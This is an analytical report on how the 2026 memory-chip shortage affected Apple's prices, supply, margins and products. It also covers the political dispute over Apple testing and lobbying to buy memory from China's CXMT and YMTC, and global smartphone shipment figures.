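Excluding refunds, Apple's products margin fell by about three points over those six months. A share of 5–6% would produce a fall of that size if Apple had done nothing to offset the cost of the shortage. But Apple was using up cheaper stock, paying less for some other parts and charging more for Macs and iPads, so the share was probably higher. This inference is weak because the products margin covers Macs, iPads and watches as well as phones, and also depends on exchange rates and which models sell best.

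The same table shows why old stock and price rises matter to Apple. If memory was a tenth of an iPhone's cost in the spring, the full increase in memory prices would have taken more than five percentage points off the phone's margin by the autumn. Apple would have needed to raise the phone's price by about $48 to earn the same dollar profit on each one, or by about $79 to keep the same percentage margin.

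## How has the shortage changed Apple's prices, supply and products?

On 25 June 2026, Apple raised US prices for every Mac and iPad, and for its speakers, television box and headset, because of the cost of memory. Prices for its three laptop lines rose by 17–18%. Apple also ran short of Macs and iPads and expected the shortages to last through the holidays, though memory was only one of the causes. It still launched a foldable phone and its first touch-screen laptops that autumn. There are few documented changes to its memory and storage options.

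### The price rises of June 2026

The new starting prices come from MacRumors' *Apple Has Raised Prices on 14 Products, Including MacBooks and More* (2026). Nellis and Soni's Reuters report from the day of the announcement, *Apple raises prices of MacBooks, iPads as memory costs skyrocket*, gives the same figures for the MacBook Neo, MacBook Air, MacBook Pro and iPad Air.

| Product | Old price | New price | Rise |
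|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Neo | $599 | $699 | 17% |
| MacBook Air (512GB) | $1,099 | $1,299 | 18% |
| MacBook Pro (1TB) | $1,699 | $1,999 | 18% |
| iMac | $1,299 | $1,499 | 15% |
| Mac mini (M4, 256GB) | $599 | $799 | 33% |
| Mac mini (M4 Pro) | $1,399 | $1,599 | 14% |
| Mac Studio (M4 Max) | $1,999 | $2,499 | 25% |
| Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | $3,999 | $5,299 | 33% |
| iPad | $349 | $449 | 29% |
| iPad mini | $499 | $599 | 20% |
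| iPad Air (128GB) | $599 | $749 | 25% |
| iPad Pro | $999 | $1,199 | 20% |
| HomePod mini | $99 | $129 | 30% |
| HomePod | $299 | $349 | 17% |
| Apple TV 4K (Wi-Fi) | $129 | $199 | 54% |
| Apple TV 4K (Wi-Fi and Ethernet) | $149 | $249 | 67% |
| Vision Pro | $3,499 | $3,699 | 6% |

Apple raised the prices of existing machines. Oreskovic pointed out that an unchanged MacBook Pro went from $1,699 on Monday to $1,999 on Thursday.

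In its statement, Apple blamed the construction of AI data centres and said it had "never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly". Tim Cook, then chief executive, had already called price increases "unavoidable" because of "significantly higher memory costs".

The timing fits that explanation. In April Apple said that its existing inventory was protecting its margins, but that higher memory costs would start to affect it by the end of June, according to Nellis and Soni. It raised prices two days before its financial quarter ended. Nabila Popal, an analyst at the research firm IDC, also saw a marketing motive. She told Reuters that announcing the rises in June would keep them out of the headlines when the new iPhones came out. Both explanations could be true, but the state of Apple's inventory is enough to explain the date.

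The price rises don't closely match the cost of the memory in each device. In Britain, both versions of the MacBook Neo went up by £100, although one has twice the storage of the other, according to the consumer organisation Which?'s guide *Apple hikes prices on popular tech*. Apple seems to have chosen a round number for each product line. Its largest percentage increases were on the Apple TV box, one of its cheapest products, because even a modest increase is a large proportion of a low price.

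The MacBook Neo probably had the most to lose from a higher price. Apple had launched it in March to win customers from cheap Windows laptops and Chromebooks, and its main attraction was its $599 price. Nellis and Soni noted that at $699 it cost as much as the XPS 13, which Dell had released the month before to compete with it. The increase doesn't seem to have ruined the Neo's sales, since Apple named it and the MacBook Pro as the main reasons for strong Mac results from July to September.

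### Price rises that Apple did not explain

Apple named memory as the cause only for the June price increases. Journalists and analysts have linked the other increases to memory.

In March, Apple updated the MacBook Air and MacBook Pro with faster processors and raised their prices. A Bloomberg report, *Apple raises MacBook Air and Pro prices in face of memory crunch* (Gurman, 2026), linked the increases to the shortage. But in June Apple said that it had shielded customers "so far" and now had to "begin" raising prices. Either the March increases had another cause, such as the new processors, or Apple overstated in June how much it had shielded customers.

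Apple didn't raise iPhone prices in June, but Popal expected it to do so later and told Oreskovic that the increase might be $100 or even $200. By 16 October, 박 had reported in a subheading that Apple had raised iPhone prices after those of MacBooks and iPads. In November, Snell wrote that Apple had raised prices "across the board". Apple therefore probably raised iPhone prices in the autumn, most likely when it launched the iPhone 18 Pro. Neither writer gives an amount, so their reports are much weaker evidence than the June price list and don't show whether Popal's guess was right.

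The iPhone Duo starts at $1,999, but it is Apple's first foldable phone, so there is no earlier price to compare it with. The price covers a folding screen and a hinge with more than 100 parts as well as the memory. Apple's first touch-screen MacBook Pro has a predecessor, but its price is also hard to interpret because buyers are paying for a new kind of screen too.

| When | What changed | Who connects it with memory |
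|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Updated MacBook Air and MacBook Pro cost more | Gurman |
| June 2026 | 14 existing products cost more | Apple |
| Autumn 2026 | iPhones cost more, by an unstated amount | 박 |
| October 2026 | iPhone Duo starts at $1,999 | New product, no earlier price |

### Which products ran short, and why

Apple's supply problems began with processors, the chips that do the computing. In January, demand for the iPhone 17 was so strong that Apple could not get enough of the advanced 3-nanometre processors that run it, according to Fortune (2026). Apple buys these from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so the iPhone would have been in short supply even if Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had had memory to spare.

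Apple's supply problems had spread by the summer. Cook told analysts on 30 July that Apple faced "very significant constraints" and had "limited flexibility in the supply chain" (Fortune, 2026). Apple expected the constraints to worsen between July and September, according to *Apple Details Supply Constraints, Memory Costs, and Siri AI Plans* (Levytam, 2026). Shrivastava said they would affect the iPhone, Mac and iPad.

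"Flexibility" here means the ability to get more parts at short notice. Apple has to order parts months ahead, based on sales forecasts. If a product sells better than expected, Apple normally asks its suppliers for more parts, and they have some spare capacity to make them. In 2026 neither the processor factories nor the memory factories had much spare capacity, so Apple could not easily make up for a forecast that was too low. iPhone revenue grew by about 20% in each of four successive quarters, so some of Apple's forecasts were evidently too low.

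The iPad was hit hardest. Its revenue fell to $6.23 billion in July to September, from $6.95 billion a year earlier, which Apple attributed to supply constraints and a difficult comparison with the previous year, according to live notes on the November earnings call by MacDailyNews (2026). The comparison was difficult because Apple had launched a popular basic iPad in 2025. Snell was unimpressed by this second explanation, which Apple also gave for its watches and headphones.

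The number of iPads sold almost certainly fell by more than the 10% drop in revenue, because Apple had raised iPad starting prices by 20–29% just before the quarter began. If the average iPad sold for 20% more than a year earlier, Apple sold about a quarter fewer of them. The true figure depends on which models people bought and on prices outside the United States. Some customers presumably decided not to pay the higher prices, though Apple did not list this as a cause of the decline.

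The Mac did much better. Its revenue rose by 24% despite the constraints, and Apple sold more Macs in the 2026 financial year than in any year before. As Snell says, nobody outside Apple can tell how much of the revenue growth came from higher prices. If the average price rose by 17%, the number of Macs sold would have grown by about 6%. That number may have grown faster, because the cheap MacBook Neo would have pulled the average price down.

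Sabih Khan, Apple's chief operating officer, was more hopeful on the November call. He said TSMC's newer 2-nanometre production lines were now making the M6 and A20 Pro processors for the latest Macs and iPhones, which reduced demand on the older lines that make processors for other Apple products. Khan still expected Macs and iPads to be short for the whole holiday quarter, and according to Snell, memory was still a problem. Since processors were becoming easier to get, memory is the most likely reason the shortage would last so long.

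Khan's warning did not include the iPhone, although it was one of the products Apple had worried about in July. The newer processor lines help explain this. Apple may also be giving iPhones priority for the memory it has. iPhones and iPads use the same low-power kind of DRAM, but an iPhone usually sells for much more, so Apple earns more from each chip it puts in one. This is a guess based on Apple's incentives, but it would fit a quarter in which iPhone revenue rose by 17.5% and iPad revenue fell.

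### Did the iPhone Duo slip to 2027?

Apple planned to start selling the Duo in more than 70 countries and regions on 23 October, and in 28 more a week later, according to EconoTimes. But on 20 October, Kitson wrote that Apple had postponed delivery until 2027 because of exceptionally strong demand.

The Duo had begun shipping by 2 November, according to Reuters' *Apple's New CEO John Ternus To Face First Earnings Test* (2026), so Kitson's statement is wrong if taken literally, since it would mean that nobody received one in 2026. Kitson was almost certainly describing the delivery dates that Apple gave to people who ordered after others had claimed the first batches. Online shops quote later dates to new customers as orders accumulate, while customers who ordered early still get their phones on the original date. Kitson doesn't make this distinction, but no other reading fits with the phone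 having already shipped.

The wait for the Duo then got shorter. Apple was continuing to "move up" delivery dates, according to a MacRumors headline from around 12 November.

Kitson mentions only demand as the reason for the delay. But wait times also depend on production speed, and Michael Parekh described production of the Duo as still ramping up in early November, which is normal for a phone with a new kind of screen and hinge. Memory probably had little to do with the delay. The memory market was as tight in November as it had been in October, so a phone held up by a lack of memory would have been unlikely to start arriving sooner. Apple could sensibly have moved chips from cheaper products to the Duo, which costs $1,999 or more. In that case, the shortage would have caused a longer wait for those products instead.

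### Changes to configurations and launches

A manufacturer can respond to expensive memory by putting less of it in each device, dropping the cheapest version of a product, or dropping the version that uses the most chips. Microsoft did the last of these in June, when it stopped selling the Xbox with two terabytes of storage, according to Oreskovic.

The clearest case at Apple is the basic Mac mini, its cheapest desktop computer. Apple had stopped selling the $599 version with 256 gigabytes of storage, then brought it back in June at $799. Withdrawing the cheapest version of a product raises the minimum a customer can spend without changing any listed price. MacRumors gives no reason for the withdrawal, so its link to the shortage is only an inference. The $200 increase was part of the June price rises, which Apple did attribute to memory.

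Apple is less able than some rivals to reduce the DRAM in its devices, because Siri AI runs partly on the device and AI models use a lot of working memory. A phone or laptop with less DRAM would be cheaper to build but worse at running Siri AI, the main new feature Apple is advertising. Apple can reduce storage more easily because storage affects how many files a customer can keep rather than what the device can do.

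Apple continued to launch new products during the shortage. Reuters lists the foldable phone, a smart home hub and the touch-screen laptops among products that began shipping in the October–December quarter, and Apple also announced a new iPad mini. In its results release, Apple (2026) quoted Ternus calling this the company's "most ambitious lineup yet".

Ternus named the Duo, the iPhone 18 Pro and the iPhone 18 Pro Max, but no standard iPhone 18. He did not give a reason, and companies plan phone launches long in advance, so any link with the memory shortage is speculation. The shortage could have played a part because a cheaper phone has less room in its price for an expensive part like memory.

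### Higher prices, lower margins or different products

On the November call Ternus warned several times that Apple had only a few ways to limit the effect of memory costs on customers, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's earnings was all about unprecedented memory costs* (2026). Apple's cheaper stock is running out, it has limited control over what other parts cost, and raising its own prices would pass the memory costs on to customers.

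If memory costs keep rising, as Ternus expected, Apple will have to charge more, earn less on each device or change what it sells. How much it gains by charging more depends on how many customers it loses, which varies a lot between products.

In this invented example, the memory in each of two devices costs $80 more than before. The first is a $600 laptop on which the maker used to earn $180 and now earns $100. If it raises the price by $100, it earns $200 per laptop, so it could lose half its customers and still make as much money as it would at the old price. The second is a $1,000 phone on which the maker used to earn $450 and now earns $370. The same increase raises that to $470, but the maker is worse off if it loses more than about a fifth of its customers.

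The case for a price rise is strongest where the extra cost has taken most of the profit. It is weaker for a profitable phone, and weaker still for the iPhone, because each customer who leaves also stops paying for Apple's services. This may be why Apple raised Mac and iPad prices first. Oreskovic similarly argues that a $300 increase on a laptop for professionals may not deter many of them, while Apple has much less room to raise prices on a mass-market product like the iPhone.

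A shortage also makes it less risky to charge more. If Apple can make only nine iPads for every ten that people want, it can lose one in ten buyers to a higher price and still sell every iPad it makes. Once supply catches up, losing those buyers would reduce sales, so the June prices may be harder to maintain.

The alternative is to accept a lower margin, which reduces Apple's profit immediately but avoids losing customers to competitors. This makes most sense for a company that expects the high costs to be temporary. Apple can afford to do it for longer than most manufacturers, but the cost grows the longer memory prices keep rising.

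According to Snell, Apple has raised prices "*and* it's eating margin", meaning it is also accepting less profit on each sale. Li (2026), in *Apple's record holiday sales outlook faces costly test from memory inflation*, expected Apple to achieve record holiday sales but have difficulty turning them into profit.

More price rises are likely if Ternus is right about memory costs in 2027. TechRadar's *Apple's CEO John Ternus warns RAM cost increases are now 'unprecedented'* predicted another round for the Mac, though Apple had not announced one. In June, Apple said it needed to "begin" raising prices, which left open the possibility of further increases. Raising prices again would be easier for the Mac than for the iPad, since Mac sales held up after the June increases.

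## Can Apple buy memory chips from China?

US law lets Apple buy memory for consumer devices from China's two main makers, CXMT and YMTC. In the summer of 2026 Apple tested CXMT's DRAM for products it sells in China. Members of Congress, Micron and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick all objected, and Apple does not appear to have announced a purchase by early December. Buying Chinese memory only for the Chinese market would probably let Apple make more iPads and Macs for other countries, but it would save very little money because CXMT charges about as much as its larger rivals.

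### What the two Chinese companies make

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) makes DRAM, and YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies) makes NAND flash. Most of the dispute has been about CXMT. Counterpoint estimates that its share of the world's DRAM revenue rose from less than 1% in 2023 to 10% by the second quarter of 2026, according to the South Korean outlet fnnews (2026). The 2025 shares of the three big makers in the table come from subtracting the changes that fnnews gives.

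| Maker | Share of DRAM revenue, 2nd quarter 2025 | 2nd quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 38% |
| SK Hynix | 39% | 25% |
| Micron | 22% | 24% |
| CXMT | 4% | 10% |

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates CXMT's share at about 11% in 2025 and expects it to reach 15% by 2028, according to *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips* (Constantin, 2026). SemiAnalysis is probably counting output rather than revenue, and CXMT sold mostly cheaper chips in 2025. CXMT should be able to process about 300,000 wafers a month at three fabs by the end of 2026, according to TechSpot.

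CXMT mainly makes phone memory, which is what Apple needs most. Much of its early growth came from LPDDR4X, an older type that the South Korean and American makers were abandoning, according to TrendForce's *CXMT* (2025). Caixin Global (2025) reported that CXMT had since introduced newer DDR5 chips, was supplying the PC maker Lenovo and claimed about 30% of China's market for low-power smartphone DRAM. By August 2026 it had reportedly begun mass production of LPDDR6, the generation after the LPDDR5X in current phones. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi has confirmed that its next flagship will use CXMT's latest mobile memory, according to iTiger's *CXMT Highlights Smartphone, AI Advances as Market Share Climbs*.

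Even Micron's chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, said in June that both Chinese companies had steadily improved, according to TrendForce (2026). They still lag in HBM, but Apple's phones and laptops don't use it. Outsiders can't judge whether CXMT can make enough good chips for a customer as large as Apple, or how much battery power those chips use. Apple should learn both from its tests, but it has not published any results.

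Supply may be a bigger obstacle than approval. Sadana also said that the "overwhelming majority" of the two companies' output stays in China. In late June the Taiwanese site TechNews reported a market rumour that CXMT had signed a long-term supply agreement worth nearly $3 billion with Tencent, the Chinese internet company. According to Zafar (2026), in *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse*, Chinese phone makers, which are also short of DRAM, would get priority over Apple too. Yang (2026), in *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full*, warned that CXMT's lack of spare capacity could leave Apple short even if Washington approved.

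CXMT does not need to offer discounts either. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 150.3 billion yuan, almost ten times as much as a year earlier, and its gross margin reached 87% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026).

YMTC is also preparing to expand. In August it completed the preparatory stage for a stock market listing, which should give it money for new technology and more capacity, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026).

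### Apple's lobbying and the reaction to it

Reports that Apple was considering the two companies go back at least to February, when Wccftech's *Apple Eyeing A Partnership With Chinese Memory Makers YMTC And CXMT* (2026) suggested that Apple might only be seeking better terms from its existing suppliers. The lobbying became public in late June. Six people told the Financial Times that Apple had first approached the Commerce Department more than a month earlier (Constantin, 2026, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*). Apple was therefore seeking Chinese memory well before it raised Mac and iPad prices on 25 June.

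By the start of July, Apple was negotiating with CXMT and YMTC about chips for devices sold in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple seeks to buy Chinese-made memory chips with lobbying push* (2026). Tim Cook had appealed to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others to soften the political reaction, and some officials had already objected. On 8 July the Financial Times reported that Apple had begun testing CXMT's DRAM for the Chinese market. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that the tests covered iPhones and MacBooks.

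Members of Congress reacted quickly. On 16 July, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, and the Democrat George Whitesides urged Lutnick not to authorise purchases (*Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick*, House Select Committee on China, 2026). Six days later, Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Lutnick whether he planned to allow them.

iClarified's *Apple and Micron Clash Before Trump Over Blacklisted Chinese Memory Chips* (2026) reported on 25 July that Micron was meanwhile lobbying the administration to reject Apple's plan. Hess (2026) argues in *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle* that the dispute could force President Trump to choose between cheaper products and domestic chip production.

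Four Republican and three Democratic senators then wrote to Cook on 29 July. They asked Apple to commit to keeping CXMT and YMTC memory out of every product, "whether sold in the United States or abroad", and to reply by 21 August. They also asked which chips Apple was testing, what technical information it had shared with the Chinese companies, and whether those companies had licences for the patents they relied on.

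Lutnick publicly objected to Apple buying Chinese memory chips on 14 August, telling the Wall Street Journal that the administration was "not in favor of that" and that he had told Apple so "plainly", according to The Next Web's *The US told Apple not to buy Chinese memory chips*. The Journal also noted that Apple might go ahead anyway.

Apple does not seem to have published a reply to the senators, though it may have answered them privately. The closest thing to a public answer in August came from Sabih Khan, Apple's chief operating officer. He would not confirm the tests but told the Journal that the shortage meant "we have to look at all options". Ternus took the same position with TIME in October. Neither gave the commitment the senators had requested.

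In late August, a rumour spread that Trump would approve the purchases as a concession to President Xi Jinping. The evidence for it was poor. In *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory*, Evans (2026) traced it largely to one social media post, and in *Trump may use Apple Chinese RAM buy request as diplomatic tool*, AppleInsider (2026) doubted that it had any basis. Two days later, in *Apple is only the test*, Han (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Washington could allow the purchases, with a meeting between the two presidents expected on 24 September. Han's sources may have had other information or may have been repeating the rumour.

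No approval appears to have followed by early December. Ternus's October interview is also some evidence against a secret approval. When Chow asked about the objections in Congress, Ternus argued for keeping options open, but permission from the White House would have been a much better answer if he had it.

### What US law forbids

Three US measures cover one or both of the Chinese companies. None of them forbids Apple to buy standard memory chips for consumer devices.

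| Measure | Company covered | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military companies list | CXMT and YMTC | The Pentagon's own contracting |
| Entity List | YMTC | What American firms may send to a listed company without a licence |
| Section 5949 | CXMT and YMTC | Federal agencies' purchases of products containing the chips, from December 2027 |

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, kept under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law, names firms it believes work with China's military. Being listed damages a company's reputation and limits the Defense Department's contracting, but it does not stop private companies from trading with the firm, as Constantin explains. Apple can legally buy a chip from CXMT much as it can from Samsung.

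An American company generally needs a licence to send goods, software or technical information covered by US export rules to a firm on the Commerce Department's Entity List. This requirement does not apply to buying from the firm. The Next Web reports that Apple would need a licence to share product information with either Chinese company, although only YMTC is on the list. That would be a serious obstacle for a custom-made part, because the supplier has to know what the customer wants. It may hardly matter for memory, because Khan said "there isn't a lot of customization", so Apple could buy one of the maker's standard chips.

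Section 5949 of a later defence law is the restriction most likely to affect Apple's choices. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not acquire products that contain CXMT or YMTC semiconductors. *Washington Pushes Back on Apple Buying Chinese Memory* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the detailed purchasing rule was still pending in August. Apple could comply by keeping Chinese memory out of the devices it sells to the US government, which is easy if those chips go only into devices for China.

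### Why Apple asked for approval it did not need

Apple wanted a promise that the Commerce Department would not add CXMT to the Entity List. According to a Reuters report relayed by AppleMagazine, the government had held off adding CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies in June to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. It could still add CXMT at any time.

Adding CXMT to the list would make it a much less reliable supplier without banning Apple from buying its chips. The Next Web argues that a listing would turn Lutnick's preference into a rule, but the same article says Apple can buy standard chips from YMTC, which is already on the list. Apple's engineers would have trouble working with CXMT on faults, and CXMT would have trouble getting American equipment and spare parts for its fabs. Semafor's *Chinese chip giant plays down US curbs* (2026) reported that CXMT has played down the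 effect of US restrictions in filings to investors, but a company that has recently gone public has an obvious reason to sound confident.

In 2022 Apple considered using YMTC's flash in iPhones. Rubio (2022), then a senator, wrote to Apple that March to object and warned that YMTC might face export controls. Chuck Schumer led an effort to stop the deal and put YMTC on the Entity List, according to MacRumors' *Senators Demand Apple Commit to Not Buying Chinese Memory Chips* (2026). Apple gave up the plan, and the Commerce Department added YMTC to the list the same year. If Apple had already built phones around those chips, it would have had to redesign the phones or depend on a supplier under export controls.

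The 2022 precedent is a weaker guide to what Apple will do in 2026, because giving up YMTC now means selling fewer iPads and Macs. Memory was getting cheaper in 2022, so Apple lost little by giving up the supplier then.

Apple also had a political reason to ask. It needs the administration's goodwill on many other matters, including possible tariffs on memory, and could lose far more by angering the White House than it would gain from one new supplier. But asking also gave Lutnick the chance to refuse. HP and Acer have started shipping laptops with CXMT memory to customers outside the United States, according to The Standard's *Trump Administration urges Apple not to buy memory chips from China*, and the government has not stopped them. Apple probably couldn't have done the same quietly, because the senators are worried about Apple in particular. They expect other buyers to follow its example.

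### Could a memory chip itself be dangerous?

The senators asked what data Chinese memory could collect from an Apple device, but they did not describe any flaw or hidden function in CXMT's or YMTC's chips. They based their case on who owns the two companies and on how Apple's money and approval would help the companies.

A DRAM chip holds sensitive data, such as messages and passwords, while the processor is using it, often in readable form. But the chip has no internet connection. It stores and returns data when the processor instructs it to, and can't send a copy to anyone. A spy would need malicious software on the device to get the data out, and software with that much access could usually read the memory no matter who made the chip.

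Sabotage is somewhat more plausible. A chipmaker could hide a circuit that changes a few bits of data when it detects a particular pattern. An attacker who already had an app on the phone could then use the error to get past the phone's defences. Ordinary DRAM has a similar weakness, called Rowhammer, in which reading one row of memory cells very rapidly can change the data in the row beside it. A deliberate version is therefore possible in principle, but customers can examine CXMT's chips, and if they found a hidden circuit, it could end the company's hopes of selling abroad.

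Flash memory is less exposed to spying because an iPhone encrypts files before writing them to storage, so YMTC couldn't read the data on its chips.

Apple's plan would also limit the chips to devices sold in China, where the government has much easier ways to get information about phone users. The direct security risk is therefore small. It would be greater if the same chips went into phones for American officials, which is the danger Section 5949 is meant to address.

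### Dependence and American chipmaking

More broadly, the senators argue that Apple would come to rely on a supplier that Beijing can control. State-owned shareholders held more than 35% of CXMT before its stock market listing, and state money had kept it going through years of heavy losses. The senators compare CXMT with China's steel, battery and shipbuilding industries, where they say subsidised producers sold below market prices until Western competitors closed.

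CXMT is not selling memory chips below cost at the moment. Its gross margin is 87%, and the senators themselves note that its prices are in some cases higher than its competitors'. But if CXMT keeps building fabs and the shortage then ends, in a few years it could have a lot of spare output to sell cheaply, just as Micron's new American factories are starting up. This is a reasonable fear, given how quickly CXMT has grown and how sharply memory prices have fallen in the past.

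It is less clear that stopping Apple from buying CXMT's chips would do much about this. CXMT made a net profit of 77.6 billion yuan (roughly $11 billion) in six months and sells everything it can make. If Apple doesn't buy a chip, a Chinese company will. Moolenaar and Whitesides wrote that every American purchase would "directly subsidize" the development of this technology by China's military, but in a shortage, an Apple order mostly changes who receives the chips, not how much CXMT earns.

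Apple's approval would help CXMT more than Apple's business would because, as the senators say, passing Apple's tests would help CXMT sell to other companies long after the shortage. Lenovo, HP, Acer and Xiaomi have already given CXMT some credibility, so Apple's approval would add less than it would have two or three years ago. It could still matter to cautious buyers such as the American cloud companies.

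The senators also doubt that the chips would stay in China. They argue that once a part has passed Apple's tests, using it worldwide is "a single procurement decision away". This is technically true, since Apple sells very similar phones everywhere. But Section 5949, which the senators cite against Apple's plan, makes that decision less likely, because Apple would have to give up federal customers or build separate devices for them.

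A cut-off by Beijing would hurt Apple much less if CXMT's memory went only into devices sold in China. Beijing already has great power over those devices because it can restrict their sale and Apple assembles many of its products in the country, so using Chinese memory would add only a little to that power. Kong Tuan Yuen, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, told Fortune (2026) that global companies are likely to treat CXMT as a second source in any case.

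Micron's objection deserves some suspicion. The company argues that Apple's purchases would damage American production, and it has committed about $250 billion to projects in New York, Idaho and Virginia. But it also sells DRAM to Apple, according to *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (Qi, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times. Micron is therefore asking the government to stop a customer from buying from a competitor, during a shortage that has made Micron extremely profitable. According to Evans, its shares fell on 24 August when the rumour of an approval spread, so investors evidently thought an approval could hurt the company.

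Micron could be right even if it has a selfish reason to make the argument, because new fabs do need customers for many years. Its case would be easier to accept if it could show it had offered Apple more memory. The senators asked Apple about this, but the answer is not public.

Four of the seven senators represent states with large memory projects: Chuck Schumer of New York, Mike Crapo and James Risch of Idaho, and Jim Banks of Indiana, where SK Hynix is building a plant. Schumer's office presented the letter partly as a defence of jobs in central New York. Apple's plan poses little threat to the Indiana plant, which will package advanced chips, mainly HBM for AI processors, and would not compete with CXMT's phone memory.

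Khanna's letter has a similar problem, because the factories it cites would not have made DRAM for an iPhone. He blames the shortage partly on the Trump administration's handling of factory subsidies promised to Samsung and SK Hynix, and argues that more allied production would have kept American companies away from Chinese memory. Increasing allied production is sensible as a general policy, but his two examples are the same Indiana plant and Samsung's Texas factories for logic chips, which do computing rather than store data.

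Apple's case is simpler. It argues that memory is scarce and few companies supply it. Both points are true, but CXMT may not be able to help much because it is as busy as the other suppliers.

### How much relief would Chinese memory bring?

Apple doesn't disclose how many devices it sells in China or how much memory it buys, so the next table relies on assumptions. The first is that China accounts for 15–20% of the 61.5 million iPhones that TechInsights estimates Apple shipped from January to March 2026. That range is roughly in line with the region's share of Apple's revenue in recent years. The true figure may be near the top of it, because iPhone sales in China rose by 23% in the first nine weeks of 2026 while the whole Chinese smartphone market shrank by 4%, according to MacRumors' *Apple Bucks China's Smartphone Slump With 23% Sales Jump* (2026). The table also assumes that CXMT, as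 a second source, supplies half the DRAM for the iPhones sold in China.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of iPhones | 15% | 20% |
| iPhones for China in a quarter | 9.2 million | 12.3 million |
| iPhones with CXMT DRAM | 4.6 million | 6.2 million |
| Share of all iPhone DRAM that CXMT supplies | 7.5% | 10% |

Apple could then put the DRAM it no longer needed for those phones into devices for other countries. If the average iPad sold for $500 in the summer of 2025 and $600 in the summer of 2026, Apple's iPad revenue implies that it sold about 13.9 million iPads in the first summer and 10.4 million in the second, a drop of 3.5 million. An iPad needs roughly as much DRAM as an iPhone, so buying from CXMT could free enough DRAM for those 3.5 million iPads, with some left over for Macs. Apple would still need the processors and flash storage, so the real gain would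 probably be smaller.

MacRumors' *Apple Testing Chinese Memory Chips in iPhones and MacBooks* (2026) reported that CXMT charged as much as the big three, and sometimes more. If Apple can't build an iPad for lack of a chip, it still gains from buying one at the full market price, as long as it makes a profit on the iPad. The article's argument that a fourth supplier only helps if its chips are cheaper is therefore wrong for a company that is running out of stock.

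Buying from CXMT would reduce Apple's costs very little. Even if CXMT gave a 20% discount on the 7.5–10% of iPhone DRAM it supplied, Apple would save only 1.5–2% of its iPhone DRAM bill. The earlier example, in which memory started at a tenth of the phone's cost, put the memory in an average iPhone at about $105 by the autumn. At that figure, Apple would save at most about $2 a phone.

Apple's attempt to use CXMT to get better terms from its current suppliers had failed by August, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Bid to Use Chinese Chipmaker as Leverage Backfires* (2026).

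CXMT could probably supply this much if it wanted to. At $105 a phone, memory for 4.6–6.2 million iPhones would cost about $480–650 million a quarter, which overstates CXMT's part because it includes flash. CXMT's second-quarter revenue was more than $10 billion, so Apple would need no more than about 6% of its output. CXMT's new production lines may provide that without reducing supply to existing customers, so the reports that CXMT is full are a weaker objection than they seem. It is harder to tell whether CXMT would choose Apple over Chinese phone makers that want the same chips and have Beijing's support.

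If CXMT did choose Apple, the Chinese phone makers would end up bidding for chips from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron instead. Apple would have more memory, but the world's total supply would not grow, at least until CXMT built more fabs.

Hess describes Apple's plan as covering all devices sold outside the United States, not only those sold in China. Apple makes more than half its sales abroad, so this broader plan could provide several times more relief than a China-only one. It would also take a much bigger share of CXMT's output and put Chinese memory into iPhones in Europe and Japan. That would make the senators' warning about the chips spreading beyond China much harder to dismiss.

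## How serious is the shortage for Apple, and when might it end?

It is fair to call the memory shortage a crisis for phone makers in 2026. Global phone shipments fell by about a fifth in the third quarter, the steepest fall the research firm IDC has recorded. Apple suffered much less. It shipped about as many iPhones as a year earlier, while its main Chinese rivals shipped roughly a third fewer phones. Apple did run short of iPads and Macs. The shortage will very likely last through 2027. Predictions that it will last until 2030 come mostly from executives at companies that sell memory or AI servers.

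### Phone shipments and prices in 2026

Smartphone makers shipped 255.3 million phones from July to September, 22% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Memory costs had risen by about 350% in a year. Nabila Popal, the IDC analyst who had expected iPhone prices to rise, said that "the worst is yet to come".

The decline was sudden. Omdia, another research firm, estimates that shipments grew by 1% in the first quarter, then fell by 6% in the second and 20% in the third. It expects a 12% fall for the whole year, which implies a fall of more than 20% in the holiday quarter if the four quarters are about equal in size.

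The table uses Omdia's third-quarter figures from Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*. The market shares and the whole last row are calculated from those figures.

| Maker | Phones shipped | Change on a year earlier | Share a year earlier | Share in 3rd quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 57.8 million | down 5% | 19% | 23% |
| Apple | 56.5 million | flat | 18% | 22% |
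| Xiaomi | 30.7 million | down 29% | 14% | 12% |
| OPPO | 23.4 million | down 39% | 12% | 9% |
| vivo | 19.3 million | down 33% | 9% | 8% |
| All others | 67.0 million | down 26% | 28% | 26% |

Apple shipped no more phones than before, and its share rose by more than four points only because other makers shipped fewer. Its shipments had still been growing in the second quarter, rising by 3% while the market shrank by 11%, according to Counterpoint figures in Newsquawk's *Global smartphone shipments fell 11% Y/Y in Q2* (2026).

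Counterpoint also gives Apple 22% of the market in the third quarter but estimates that Apple's shipments fell (Rojas, 2026, *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*). It attributes the fall to Apple launching no standard iPhone 18 in September, which left the company with fewer new models to send to shops. Omdia reports that Apple has delayed that phone until 2027. IDC also blames the smaller lineup for a 4.3% fall in Apple's shipments in China, where the whole market shrank by 15.4%.

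Omdia's flat figure for Apple may also include some sales that would otherwise have come later. Shops and operators stocked up on iPhones because they expected prices to rise, and they will need fewer in the following months.

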